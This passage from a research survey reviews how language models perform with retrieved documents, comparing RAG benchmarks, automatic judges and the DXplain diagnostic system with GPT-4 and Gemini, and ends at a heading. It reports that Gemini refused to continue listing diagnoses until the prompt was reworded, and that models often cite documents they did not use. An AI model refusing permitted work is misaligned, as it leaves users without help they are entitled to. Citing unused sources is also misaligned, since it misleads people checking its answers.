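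Language models answer far more questions correctly when given one correct document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on almost 1,300 short questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written from drug reference pages, news reports and Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o answered 47% correctly without a document and 94% with the source document in the prompt. Its score on questions about recent news rose from 9% to 97%. Llama 3, a small open model, improved from 23% to about 80% overall.

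GPT-4o got 14% of the drug-dose questions wrong even when it was given a single true document that contained the answer. These are close to the best conditions retrieval can offer, and real searches return worse material.

### The passages lack the answer

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RGB, an early test of this kind. They had ChatGPT write questions from recent news stories, so that models could not answer from training, and checked the answers by hand. They then searched the web for each question and separated the chunks of text that contained the answer from those that were only on the topic. Each prompt included five chunks. RGB has 600 basic questions, half in English and half in Chinese, plus 400 for special tests.

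To test whether models would decline to answer, the researchers gave them five chunks of text that all lacked the answer and instructed them to reply in that case with a fixed sentence about insufficient information. One question asked who would direct the film *Irredeemable*. The answer is Jeymes Samuel, but the supplied text connected the film with another director, Adam McKay, without stating that he would direct it. ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model, answered McKay.

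ChatGPT declined only 45% of the English questions, the highest rate among the six models. This was a generous count, in which ChatGPT also judged whether each reply amounted to a refusal. It produced the required sentence only 25% of the time, so software that watched for that sentence, perhaps to trigger another search, would have missed almost half of its refusals.

Those models date from 2023, and five of the six were small. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study done largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues tested larger ones. They call a set of passages sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition needs no answer key, so software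 can apply it while a system is running. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

Adding documents made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 34% to 31%. Much of this drop is desirable, since the documents did answer some of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined.

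The large models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions whose passages were insufficient, because they remembered the answer, guessed well on a yes-or-no question, or filled a gap in the text from training. A system that refused all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when to answer, which raised the share of answers that were right by 2% to 10%. They also trained open models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

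### Relevant and irrelevant passages together

The RGB researchers also mixed chunks that contained the answer with chunks that did not, always keeping the total at five. ChatGPT and ChatGLM2-6B scored as follows on the English questions:

| Irrelevant chunks out of five | ChatGPT | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 91% |
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 90% | 77% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% |

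ChatGPT performed well until only one useful chunk was left, when its performance dropped. Irrelevant text does not fully explain the drop, because each irrelevant chunk also replaced one that repeated the answer.

One question was about Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022. A relevant chunk gave the total, $18.76 billion, and another gave revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion. Both figures were correct, but ChatGLM2-6B reported the smaller one as the total. A database with separate columns for total and automotive revenue would keep them apart, although an error in translating the question into a query could still select the wrong column. Rumours caused similar mistakes. When asked for the name of Apple's headset, ChatGLM2-6B gave "Apple Reality Pro", a name from speculation before the launch, though another chunk gave the actual name, Vision Pro.

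Questions that needed facts from several chunks were much harder. The best English score was only 60% with no irrelevant text, and 43% when two of the five chunks were irrelevant. Asked for the World Cup groups of France and Germany, ChatGLM2-6B put both in Group D, but Germany was in Group E. The shop's return policy posed the same kind of problem. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reuses RGB to test systems that retrieve from a graph.

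Larger models are less affected by extra text, but it can still lower their accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the correct one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 92%, and Claude Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, fell from 94% to 84%.

### Documents that contradict the model's memory

For another part of RGB, the researchers collected questions that ChatGPT could already answer, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature (Abdulrazak Gurnah). They retrieved documents for each question and replaced the correct answer in them with a false one. The instructions warned the model that documents might contain errors and told it to point them out and give the right answer.

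ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents, but only 9% when given documents altered to contain errors. It pointed out an error only 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that RAG assumes the model lacks the knowledge it needs, so a model that trusts its documents is working as designed. They still consider this a serious problem for systems that search the open web.

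ClashEval also varies how false the document is. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in the documents, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names slightly or absurdly. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20. When the document stated 45, GPT-4o answered 45. When it stated 300, GPT-4o went back to 20. Across the models tested, the further a document's answer was from the model's own, the less likely the model was to follow it. A tenfold overdose is therefore easier for a model to catch than one that is 50% too high, and a human reader would probably also find the smaller error harder to spot.

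When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. (The same study also gives a rate of 30% for GPT-4o, but that figure appears to use a pool twice as large, which includes cases where the document was right.) When only the document was right, both models followed it 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at rejecting false documents without being less likely to accept true ones.

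The questions have flaws because GPT-4o wrote them. For example, the reference answer for the Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating is 49.45, which omits the minutes. GPT-4o gave the same figure without documents, then switched to a time about 50% longer when a document contained it. The question tests which source a model prefers, but it is weak evidence of whether the model knows the record.

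FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a model's answers follow the passages it is given. It has 4,992 pairs of questions and passages. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, describes the expected replies. If the passage lacks the answer, the model should reply "unknown" or something similar. If two passages disagree, it should report the conflict. If a passage contradicts common knowledge, it should still give the passage's answer. Software scores the replies by matching them against the expected text, so a reply that contains the right words can pass even if it also contains something false.

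According to *HalluLens* (2025), another collection of tests that uses FaithEval, models struggle most with passages that contradict common knowledge and often fall back on what they learned in training. This seems to conflict with ChatGPT's 9% on RGB, where it accepted nearly everything. A plausible explanation is ClashEval's finding that models tend to accept small errors and reject absurd ones, since a passage that contradicts common knowledge is closer to absurd.

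### Correct passages and longer answers

Most of the tests so far ask for a name or a number. Longer answers give a model more room to add unsupported claims. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models write 17,790 responses from supplied material. The models answered everyday questions from three passages, summarized news stories, and described restaurants and bars from database records and customer reviews. Two people independently marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the material or had no basis in it, and a third stepped in when they disagreed considerably.

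In one example, a passage about ultrasound scans in pregnancy states that 3D scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model instead advised booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict. A better search would not have prevented the error, because the correct passage was already in the prompt.

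The annotators found at least one passage that contradicted or added to the supplied material in 43% of all responses. GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, produced such passages in 5% of its answers to questions and 28% of its business descriptions. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, produced them in about half of its answers to questions. Invented additions were more common than contradictions, and in question answering and summaries they tended to come near the end. Niu and colleagues also count true statements that the material does not mention, so their rates would be lower under this report's definition.

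The business descriptions are also relevant to curated systems, because part of the input was structured data. Some models treated an empty field as "no", in effect making the closed-world assumption without stating it in the output. If the outdoor-seating field was blank, for instance, such a model might state that there was no outdoor seating. A language model that uses a curated database could make the same error, even if every entry is correct.

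*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of this kind, built by Google researchers. The test has 1,719 requests, written by people, about documents of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each prompt tells the model to use only the document. Other language models judge the replies, rejecting any that don't properly address the request, because a vague reply could otherwise get full marks. They also fail any reply that makes even one unsupported claim. An answer with 20 supported statements and one unsupported one would score 0 on this test, compared with 20/21 on the faithfulness fraction.

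Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the judges and published scores for 15 models in December 2025. The table gives eight of them, with results from a separate closed-book test of difficult factual questions for comparison:

| Model | Grounded in the document | Closed-book facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
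| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 43% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |

Newer models have since appeared, but the table suggests that progress in knowing facts does not guarantee progress in keeping to the document, or the reverse. Gemini 3 Pro knew far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept to the document slightly less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash knew little but was among the best at keeping to the document. A developer choosing a model for RAG should therefore look at the first column.

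Vectara runs a narrower leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarize a document, as scored by Vectara's own detection software. The company has replaced its original test with a larger, harder one meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard is a useful second source of evidence on summaries, although Vectara sells RAG software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

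### How reliable the automatic judges are

Most recent scores depend on a language model's verdict. For the updated FACTS test, the judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and each model's score is the average of their two verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
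| Ungrounded answers that the judge passed (of 68) | 35 | 22 |
| Grounded answers that the judge failed (of 252) | 42 | 69 |
| Agreement with the human raters | 76% | 72% |

A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time without catching a single ungrounded answer. The judges for the original version were also poor at catching ungrounded answers, passing between 32% and 56% of them with the instructions that Jacovi and colleagues chose.

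These errors narrow the range of scores. If the rates in the table held for every model, one that never strayed from the document would score about 78%, and one that always strayed would score about 42%. The rates must vary in practice, since o3 scored only 36%, although replies that failed to address the request may also have lowered its score. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% may be close to the highest score these judges would give, and small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. Language models also tend to favour their own output, so the test uses judges from two companies. The four highest scores all went to models from those companies.

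Judges can also flag responses that are supported. On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo flagged 98% of the responses in which people had found unsupported content, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model that Niu and colleagues trained on their annotations, caught 81% and was right about 77% of its flags. They also used it to filter two small models' responses to each prompt, keeping one only if it had no flagged text. The share of kept responses with unsupported content fell from 52% to 19%, partly because neither response passed for 122 of the 450 prompts.

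Reasoning before the verdict doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 study of judges, found that it improves accuracy overall but can make a judge miss more hallucinations at the strict settings that allow few false alarms. Methods that need less computation and measure how similar an answer is to its sources do worse still. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested one on RAGTruth's question-answering responses and reported a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4 the pattern reversed, and unsupported answers looked more like the passages than supported ones did. One unsupported answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, closely followed the wording of its sources but added something they did not contain.

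The two human annotators for RAGTruth agreed 92% of the time on whether a response contained unsupported content, and 79% of the time on exactly which words were unsupported. To make an automatic score informative, its publisher should at least report how the automatic judge compares with people, as Google and the RAGTruth team do.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

A model can answer from memory and then cite a document for that answer, which is called post-rationalization. A judge that compares the answer with its source cannot detect this. Wallat and colleagues tested for it by altering the documents in a model's prompt and checking which ones it then cited. They found that up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful.

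ClashEval did not study citations, but its results support the same concern. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without a document, so for those questions a correct answer with a correct citation is no evidence that the model used the document. When the researchers put false information in the document, GPT-4o still gave its original correct answer in 33% of these cases. It would have given the same answer if the document had been true, and a citation to it would have looked correct.

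A lawyer who wants to know whether one statement is true can read the cited case, however the model arrived at the statement. But a firm that checks 50 citations and finds them all correct may be wrong to conclude that the tool answers from its documents. If the questions were about well-known law, the model may have answered from memory.

The firm could test whether an answer depends on the passage it cites by removing that passage, or altering a date in it, and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not depend on that passage, though it may have found the same fact in another one. Testers can also choose questions that a model cannot answer from memory, which is why the RGB benchmark uses fresh news. A correct answer is then much better evidence that the model used its documents.

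### Following the documents or correcting them

A model that sticks to its documents repeats their mistakes, and a model that corrects them is no longer faithful to them. Suppose a document falsely names Smith as the winner of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. Three possible replies would fare as follows under the published scoring rules:

| Reply | RGB | FaithEval | FACTS grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
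| "Smith" | Wrong | Right | Grounded |
| "Gurnah" | Right, but with no warning | Wrong | Not grounded |
| "The document names Smith, but the winner was Gurnah" | Right, with the error detected | Probably right, because it contains "Smith" | Not grounded, because the document does not mention Gurnah |

Most users would want the last reply, which gives the document's claim and, separately, the correction. But a strict grounding test would fail it for using outside knowledge, and training a model to do well on such tests may make that kind of reply less common.

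Developers can make a model rely more on the documents or more on its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents more when told to adhere to them strictly than when invited to use its judgement. They also tried a more systematic method, in which the model answers once with the document and once without, and software keeps the answer in which the model was relatively more confident. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. Its rate of adopting false documents fell from 30% to 11%, but its rate of wrongly rejecting true ones rose from 2% to 9%. Wu and colleagues had falsified many of the documents in this test. In a collection where nearly all the documents are right, the same method could do more harm than good.

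How far a language model should trust retrieved documents over its own memory depends on the source of the documents. A shop's own document settles what its return policy is, so a model that changed the stated 14 days to the more usual 30 would be wrong. Pages from an open web search deserve more suspicion. Legal databases fall in between, because a genuine court decision may no longer be the law. A program that answers from a curated knowledge model has no memory of its own to compare with the entries, so it repeats a wrong entry until a person corrects it.

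## Medical answers from hand-built knowledge: a diagnostic expert system and a clinical ontology

A curated model needs people who keep correcting its entries, and DXplain, a diagnostic program from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, has had them since 1984. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms, signs and test results, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. It is an expert system, so no language model writes its answers. The first version, released in 1986, covered about 500 diseases. The hospital licenses DXplain to other hospitals and medical schools, and reports that tens of thousands of doctors and students have used it.

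In 2025 the program's developers published a comparison with two large language models. Neither model had documents to search, so the study does not show how RAG would have performed.

### How DXplain ranks diagnoses

The knowledge base holds more than 2,680 disease profiles and more than 6,100 clinical findings, according to Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*. Hundreds of thousands of data points describe the links between them. The hospital's own description gives lower totals, perhaps because it is older, and an average of 53 findings per disease.

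Each link between a finding and a disease has one number for how often the finding occurs in people with the disease and another for how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of that disease. These numbers can differ widely, as with influenza, where most patients have a fever but a fever alone is weak evidence because many illnesses cause one. Each finding also has an importance score from 1 to 5 for how much it needs explaining, whatever the disease turns out to be. Each disease has a rough prevalence, from very common to very rare, and a score from 1 to 5 for how much it would matter if a doctor overlooked it.

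DXplain combines these values using a modified form of Bayesian reasoning, a way of updating the odds of an explanation as evidence comes in. In its standard form, the rule for comparing disease A with disease B after one finding is

odds of A against B = (prevalence of A / prevalence of B) × (frequency of the finding in A / frequency of the finding in B)

Suppose A is 100 times as common as B, and 80% of patients with either disease have a fever. For a patient with a fever, the second fraction is 1, so A remains 100 times as likely as B. Suppose the patient also has an unusual blood protein that occurs in 60% of patients with B and 0.2% of patients with A. The second fraction for the protein is 0.002/0.6, or 1/300, so the odds become 100/300, and B is now three times as likely as A. If whoever wrote B's profile had left out the protein, the program could not apply that factor and would still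 rate A as far more likely.

DXplain uses coarse values that people assigned, so its arithmetic differs from this example, but it favors common diseases in a similar way.

For any disease on the list, DXplain shows which of the patient's findings support it, which further findings would strengthen the case, and which findings would be unusual for it. Every suggestion comes from a stored profile, so DXplain cannot make up a disease or a link between a disease and a symptom, but it can still rank the wrong disease first.

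### The 36 test cases

Feldman and colleagues used 36 difficult cases based on real patients at three academic medical centres. Definitive tests, later follow-up or autopsy had established each diagnosis, and the case writers had removed any detail that would reveal it. DXplain's developers had received the cases more than 20 years earlier and report that they never used them to build the program. They also searched the internet and queried generative AI systems, and found no sign that the cases had been published. Published cases and their solutions may have been in a language model's training data.

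DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so people had to translate each case history. Six hospital doctors with no connection to DXplain, three to each case, marked all the clinical findings and, separately, those they considered relevant to the diagnosis. Two members of the DXplain team then kept the findings that at least two of the three doctors had marked and matched them to the program's terms. Neither the doctors nor the team members knew the diagnoses. For laboratory tests, the program stores only relative values such as "high" or "normal".

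The doctors agreed closely on which findings the histories contained, but much less on which were relevant. In a sample of cases, all three marked 91% of the findings on the full list. On the list of relevant findings, all three marked only 20%, and half were marked by only one doctor. DXplain may always give the same answer for the same findings, but two doctors using it on the same patient could easily enter different ones.

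The language models were GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5, in the versions available in March 2024. The researchers gave them the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini stopped giving diagnoses and replied that it was only a language model. The researchers changed the opening of the prompt to "To the best of your ability as a language model", and it resumed.

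An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis, or an accepted synonym, appeared anywhere in the top 25:

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, without laboratory results | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) | 20 (56%) | 18 (50%) |
| Listed, with laboratory results | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) |
| In the top five, without laboratory results | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) |
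| In the top five, with laboratory results | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) | 14 (39%) | 14 (39%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant, and the test was too small to distinguish systems with such similar scores. With laboratory results, DXplain led GPT-4 by three cases, or by one when only the top five diagnoses counted. Rough 95% confidence intervals are 56% to 84% for DXplain's 72% and 48% to 78% for GPT-4's 64%.

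The 72% also depends on entering every finding. Feldman and colleagues chose that version because a future link to electronic health records would probably work that way. Doctors who use DXplain today enter only the findings they think are relevant, and with only those entered, DXplain listed the same number of diagnoses as GPT-4.

DXplain also had some help in this test. Trained people did its translation, using the agreement of several doctors to filter out individual errors, and its developers chose the matching terms. A hospital that used a language model for this work would add the risk of translation errors. The developers' early work suggests that a language model can do it reliably, but they have not tested DXplain with a language model on these cases. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, the press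 release for the study, lists no disclosures, although the hospital that employs the researchers sells licences to DXplain.

Whether a system lists the correct diagnosis is a measure of accuracy. The study did not test whether the systems had grounds for the other diagnoses they listed, and most of a list of 25 was bound to be wrong because each case had one reference diagnosis. The study therefore gives no hallucination rate for any of the three systems. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* recounts earlier research that did look at the other diagnoses. Berner and coworkers asked clinical experts to judge what the leading programs suggested, and the experts found on average only 19% to 37% of the suggestions reasonable.

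### Errors inside the knowledge base

DXplain missed nine diagnoses in all four versions of the test. All 36 diseases had profiles, so missing profiles caused none of these misses. Feldman and colleagues traced them to several causes, and gave examples rather than a count for each.

Some patients had a rare disease and only vague findings, such as fever, chills and anaemia. Many diseases fit such findings about equally well, so DXplain ranks them by prevalence, and the rare disease falls outside the top 25. A doctor might well start with the common diseases too. Some versions of DXplain list the leading rare diseases separately, which reduces the problem.

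In another case the history itself was misleading. The patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) but none of the classic findings, and had been ill for two weeks, which is unusually long. According to the notes, a head scan had also shown no such bleeding. A program that relies on recorded findings has little chance of diagnosing such a case, however good its knowledge base.

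Two other examples involved mistakes in the knowledge base. One patient had cryoglobulinaemia, a condition in which certain blood proteins clump together in the cold. A blood test had found one such protein, a monoclonal IgM kappa protein, but DXplain's profile of the disease did not include that finding. It therefore could not count one of the patient's most useful clues towards the right diagnosis.

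The other patient had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, after three weeks of chest pain. Dissections usually come on suddenly, so the profile rightly treated a long history as evidence against one. But it gave that evidence too much weight, so DXplain ranked the diagnosis too low while following its knowledge base faithfully.

These errors survived decades of maintenance by medical specialists until a set of cases with known diagnoses exposed them. The knowledge base has hundreds of thousands of data points, so it probably contains other errors that no test has found. The advantage of a curated model is that a person can find the entry responsible for an error and change it. Adding the missing protein to one profile is simple and applies to every later patient. Changing a weight is harder, because a smaller penalty for a long history would also rank aortic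 dissection higher for many people whose chest pain has another cause. The developers would have to rerun other cases to check whether the change had made other diagnoses worse.

Language models could help find gaps in DXplain's knowledge base. GPT-4 and Gemini each listed four of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed, and together they listed six. Feldman and colleagues suggest asking the models to justify those six answers and using the replies to look for gaps. DXplain could also help the models, since it listed seven of the 12 diagnoses that GPT-4 missed and nine of the 14 that Gemini missed.

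These counts include every case in which a system listed the diagnosis for any version of the case. DXplain found 27 of the 36 diagnoses, and DXplain and GPT-4 together found 31, or 86%. To use both systems, a doctor would have to read up to 50 names per case. DXplain also had four attempts at each case, while GPT-4 had two. DXplain alone found seven diagnoses and GPT-4 alone found four, which is weak evidence that DXplain is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time.

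### What newer models score

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are now old, and more recent figures come from other sets of cases. The most similar set is the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, a long-running series of difficult diagnoses. GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in 68% of 75 of these cases, according to *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (2024). That is close to its 64% on Feldman's cases. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 61 cases from the journal's series. It listed the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time with reasoning off and up to 82.5% with it on.

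So a newer model would probably do better than GPT-4 on Feldman's cases, and might outperform DXplain. But the journal publishes its cases with their solutions, so the training data may have included some of them, and some of the improvement could come from memorization.

In the same study, when the prompt included a clinician's reasoning that omitted the true diagnosis, the 21 model configurations listed that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while the GPT-5 versions with more reasoning lost less than 5. DXplain takes findings and has no field for a doctor's theory, although a theory can still influence which findings the doctor enters.

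Later models score higher still at naming the disease. On the 333 tasks of *KlinikeBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 91% of diagnoses right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 87%. But the benchmark also checks whether a model asks the necessary questions and carries out the required clinical steps. Only 29% of Claude Opus 5's attempts and 24% of GPT-6 Astra's passed every check.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested 21 models on 29 published cases. The models received each case in stages. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all of them named the right disease more than 90% of the time once they had the full information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses. DXplain produces this kind of list, but Feldman's scoring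 used a much easier standard, requiring only that the right name appear somewhere on it. Nobody applied the stricter standard to DXplain.

### Rare diseases, where the curated tool led clearly

Rare genetic diseases are a larger test of hand-built medical knowledge, because more than 10,000 rare diseases exist, far more than DXplain has profiles for. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a tool that many genetics laboratories use. Exomiser matches a patient's features against profiles of known diseases. It describes those features in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a shared vocabulary of physical and clinical abnormalities.

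The study used 5,213 cases from published reports, which experts had already coded in that vocabulary. Exomiser received the codes, and the language models received the same information as text generated from a template. Software then matched each disease the models named to an entry in a disease ontology, so no person had to judge whether an answer was close enough.

| Correct diagnosis | Exomiser | Best language model (o1-preview) |
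|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

With thousands of cases, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that curated profiles help most with diseases so rare that a model's training text contains little about them. Most of the models date from 2024, though, and the researchers gave them no documents to search. The format also favoured Exomiser, since lists of coded features are its normal input, and the models had no narrative to work from. The Monarch Initiative, the research group that built Exomiser, also maintains the disease ontology and hosts the software that wrote the prompts.

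Another limit of both Feldman's study and this one is that people had already translated each patient's case into the tool's vocabulary. A language model reading real notes would be most likely to make mistakes at that step.

### Joining a medical ontology or graph to a language model

Developers can also connect a curated knowledge model to a language model, so that a doctor can ask questions in ordinary words. Taha, Morsey and Ali (2026), in *Ontology-grounded knowledge graphs for mitigating hallucinations in large language models*, use knowledge graphs tied to an ontology to reduce hallucinations in answers to clinical questions. Such a graph may not help, because the language model might already produce the same facts without it, or might do just as well when given them as text.

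Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested both possibilities in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They appear to work for Samyama, whose graph database they used, so they had no obvious reason to look for results unfavourable to graphs.

The researchers first loaded PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. They took their questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a language model found the relevant entries and wrote a query in Cypher, a query language for graphs. The database ran the query, and a second model used the results to choose an answer. At first the query-writing model made up names for the entries, and none of its queries returned anything. After the researchers had it search for the real names first and restricted it to those, 82% of the queries returned data. The early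 failures were errors in translating questions into queries, since the graph already contained the facts.

The graph made no significant difference to any model:

| Answering model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, with graph | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71% | 73% | 23% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 90% | 23% | 100% |
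| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 92% | 21% | 100% |

The two columns on the right come from a second graph, filled with fictional drugs and diseases. The questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and with the graph every model was nearly perfect. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when it contains information the model lacks. In a set that mixed well-known and invented facts, models got every well-known fact right with or without the graph, and the graph made a difference only for the invented ones. A program with no language model also answered every question in the mixed set, because its developers had written the lookups in advance.

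In a further test, the researchers put the relevant text passage straight into the model's prompt. The model scored 100% on 80 questions about invented facts, the same as with the graph. The graph required less model use, because a model read each of the 40 facts only once and the database answered repeat questions. But the test gives no evidence that structure makes answers more accurate than text does. The text condition skipped the search, so it shows RAG at its best. The questions were also simple lookups, the easiest kind for a graph.

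Models can guess some facts that are new to them. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators had approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Without the graph, the models got about 84% right, often because drug names follow conventions. A name ending in "-penem", for example, belongs to a family of antibiotics. The models nearly always failed on pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name contains no such clue, and the graph supplied the answer. A hospital that wants to know whether its graph improves answers should therefore test it on facts that a model cannot guess.

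In a pilot with only eight MedQA questions, the graph seemed to help weak models by 25 points and hurt the strongest by 12.5, but both effects disappeared when the researchers used up to 200 questions.

Strong models may also gain little from retrieved documents on general medical questions. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru report that a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general-purpose models with two clinical RAG products. The general-purpose models scored higher for answer quality on exam questions, on a benchmark scored by doctors' criteria, and on real questions from clinicians. A doctor may still prefer a somewhat less accurate tool if she can check its sources and they support its answers.

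### How often medical studies check the evidence

Most studies of medical RAG do not test whether answers are grounded in the retrieved evidence. Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of these models in health care that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. They counted a study as testing grounding or faithfulness only if it compared the output with the retrieved evidence, not if it only marked answers right or wrong against a reference.

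| What the study tested | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports the answer | 41 of 157 | 26% |
| The quality of the search, separately from the answer | 47 of 157 | 30% |
| Support for individual claims, sentences or citations | 22 of 157 | 14% |
| Whether sources exist, are accurate and support the text citing them | 12 of 157 | 8% |
| How the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 | 6% |

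The remaining 116 studies, or 74%, reported no check of whether the evidence supported the answer. Some researchers may have checked without reporting it, which would make the true share that checked higher. But Zhao and colleagues included words such as "grounding" and "hallucination" in their search, so their collection may lean towards studies that address this question.

Of the 94 studies in which people graded the answers, only 26 reported how well the graders agreed. Of the 41 that used a language model as the judge, 15 described any step to guard against bias in its verdicts. Few studies tested a system with doctors at work. In total, 140 studies evaluated systems only offline, on benchmarks or prepared cases, and only three covered a system in real use.

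Studies of graph-based systems checked the graph even less often. All 27 measured the final answers, but only six tested whether the graph was correct. The other 21 would not have caught a missing link like the one in DXplain's cryoglobulinaemia profile unless a test question happened to depend on it.

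## Complex Wikipedia questions answered from text search and from a graph

Few studies compare text search and a graph using the same questions, language model and source material. *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026) does this with Wikipedia articles. The researchers work at the National Innovation Centre for Data at Newcastle University, and Neo4j, which sells a graph database, funded the research.

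The graph stores the layout of articles and the links between them. It holds no facts that a program could reason over, so it is not a curated knowledge model. Both retrieval systems therefore do RAG, but they find the text in different ways.

### Questions that need dozens of pages

The questions come from *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,315 questions. Paid workers wrote them while playing roles such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One question asks which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients, and answering it takes evidence from 871 Wikipedia pages. The average question needs 43 pages, though half need 12 or fewer.

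Such questions were too complex to reasonably answer in one step, so workers first divided each into smaller questions, such as listing the prizewinners and then finding each winner's birthplace. Other workers answered the smaller questions from Wikipedia, and a program did the counting and comparing. About two-thirds of the evidence was in tables.

Many of the answers are lists, so Wolfson and colleagues measured precision, the share of items in an answer that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct items that the answer includes. They combined the two into a score out of 100. GPT-4o scored 49 without any documents and 37 with 20 documents from a keyword search. It scored 59 with all the correct evidence in its prompt, so poor search was only part of the problem. When GPT-4o answered from memory, its recall fell from 61% for lists of two to five items to 28% for lists of 101 to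 500.

### How the Newcastle team built the graph

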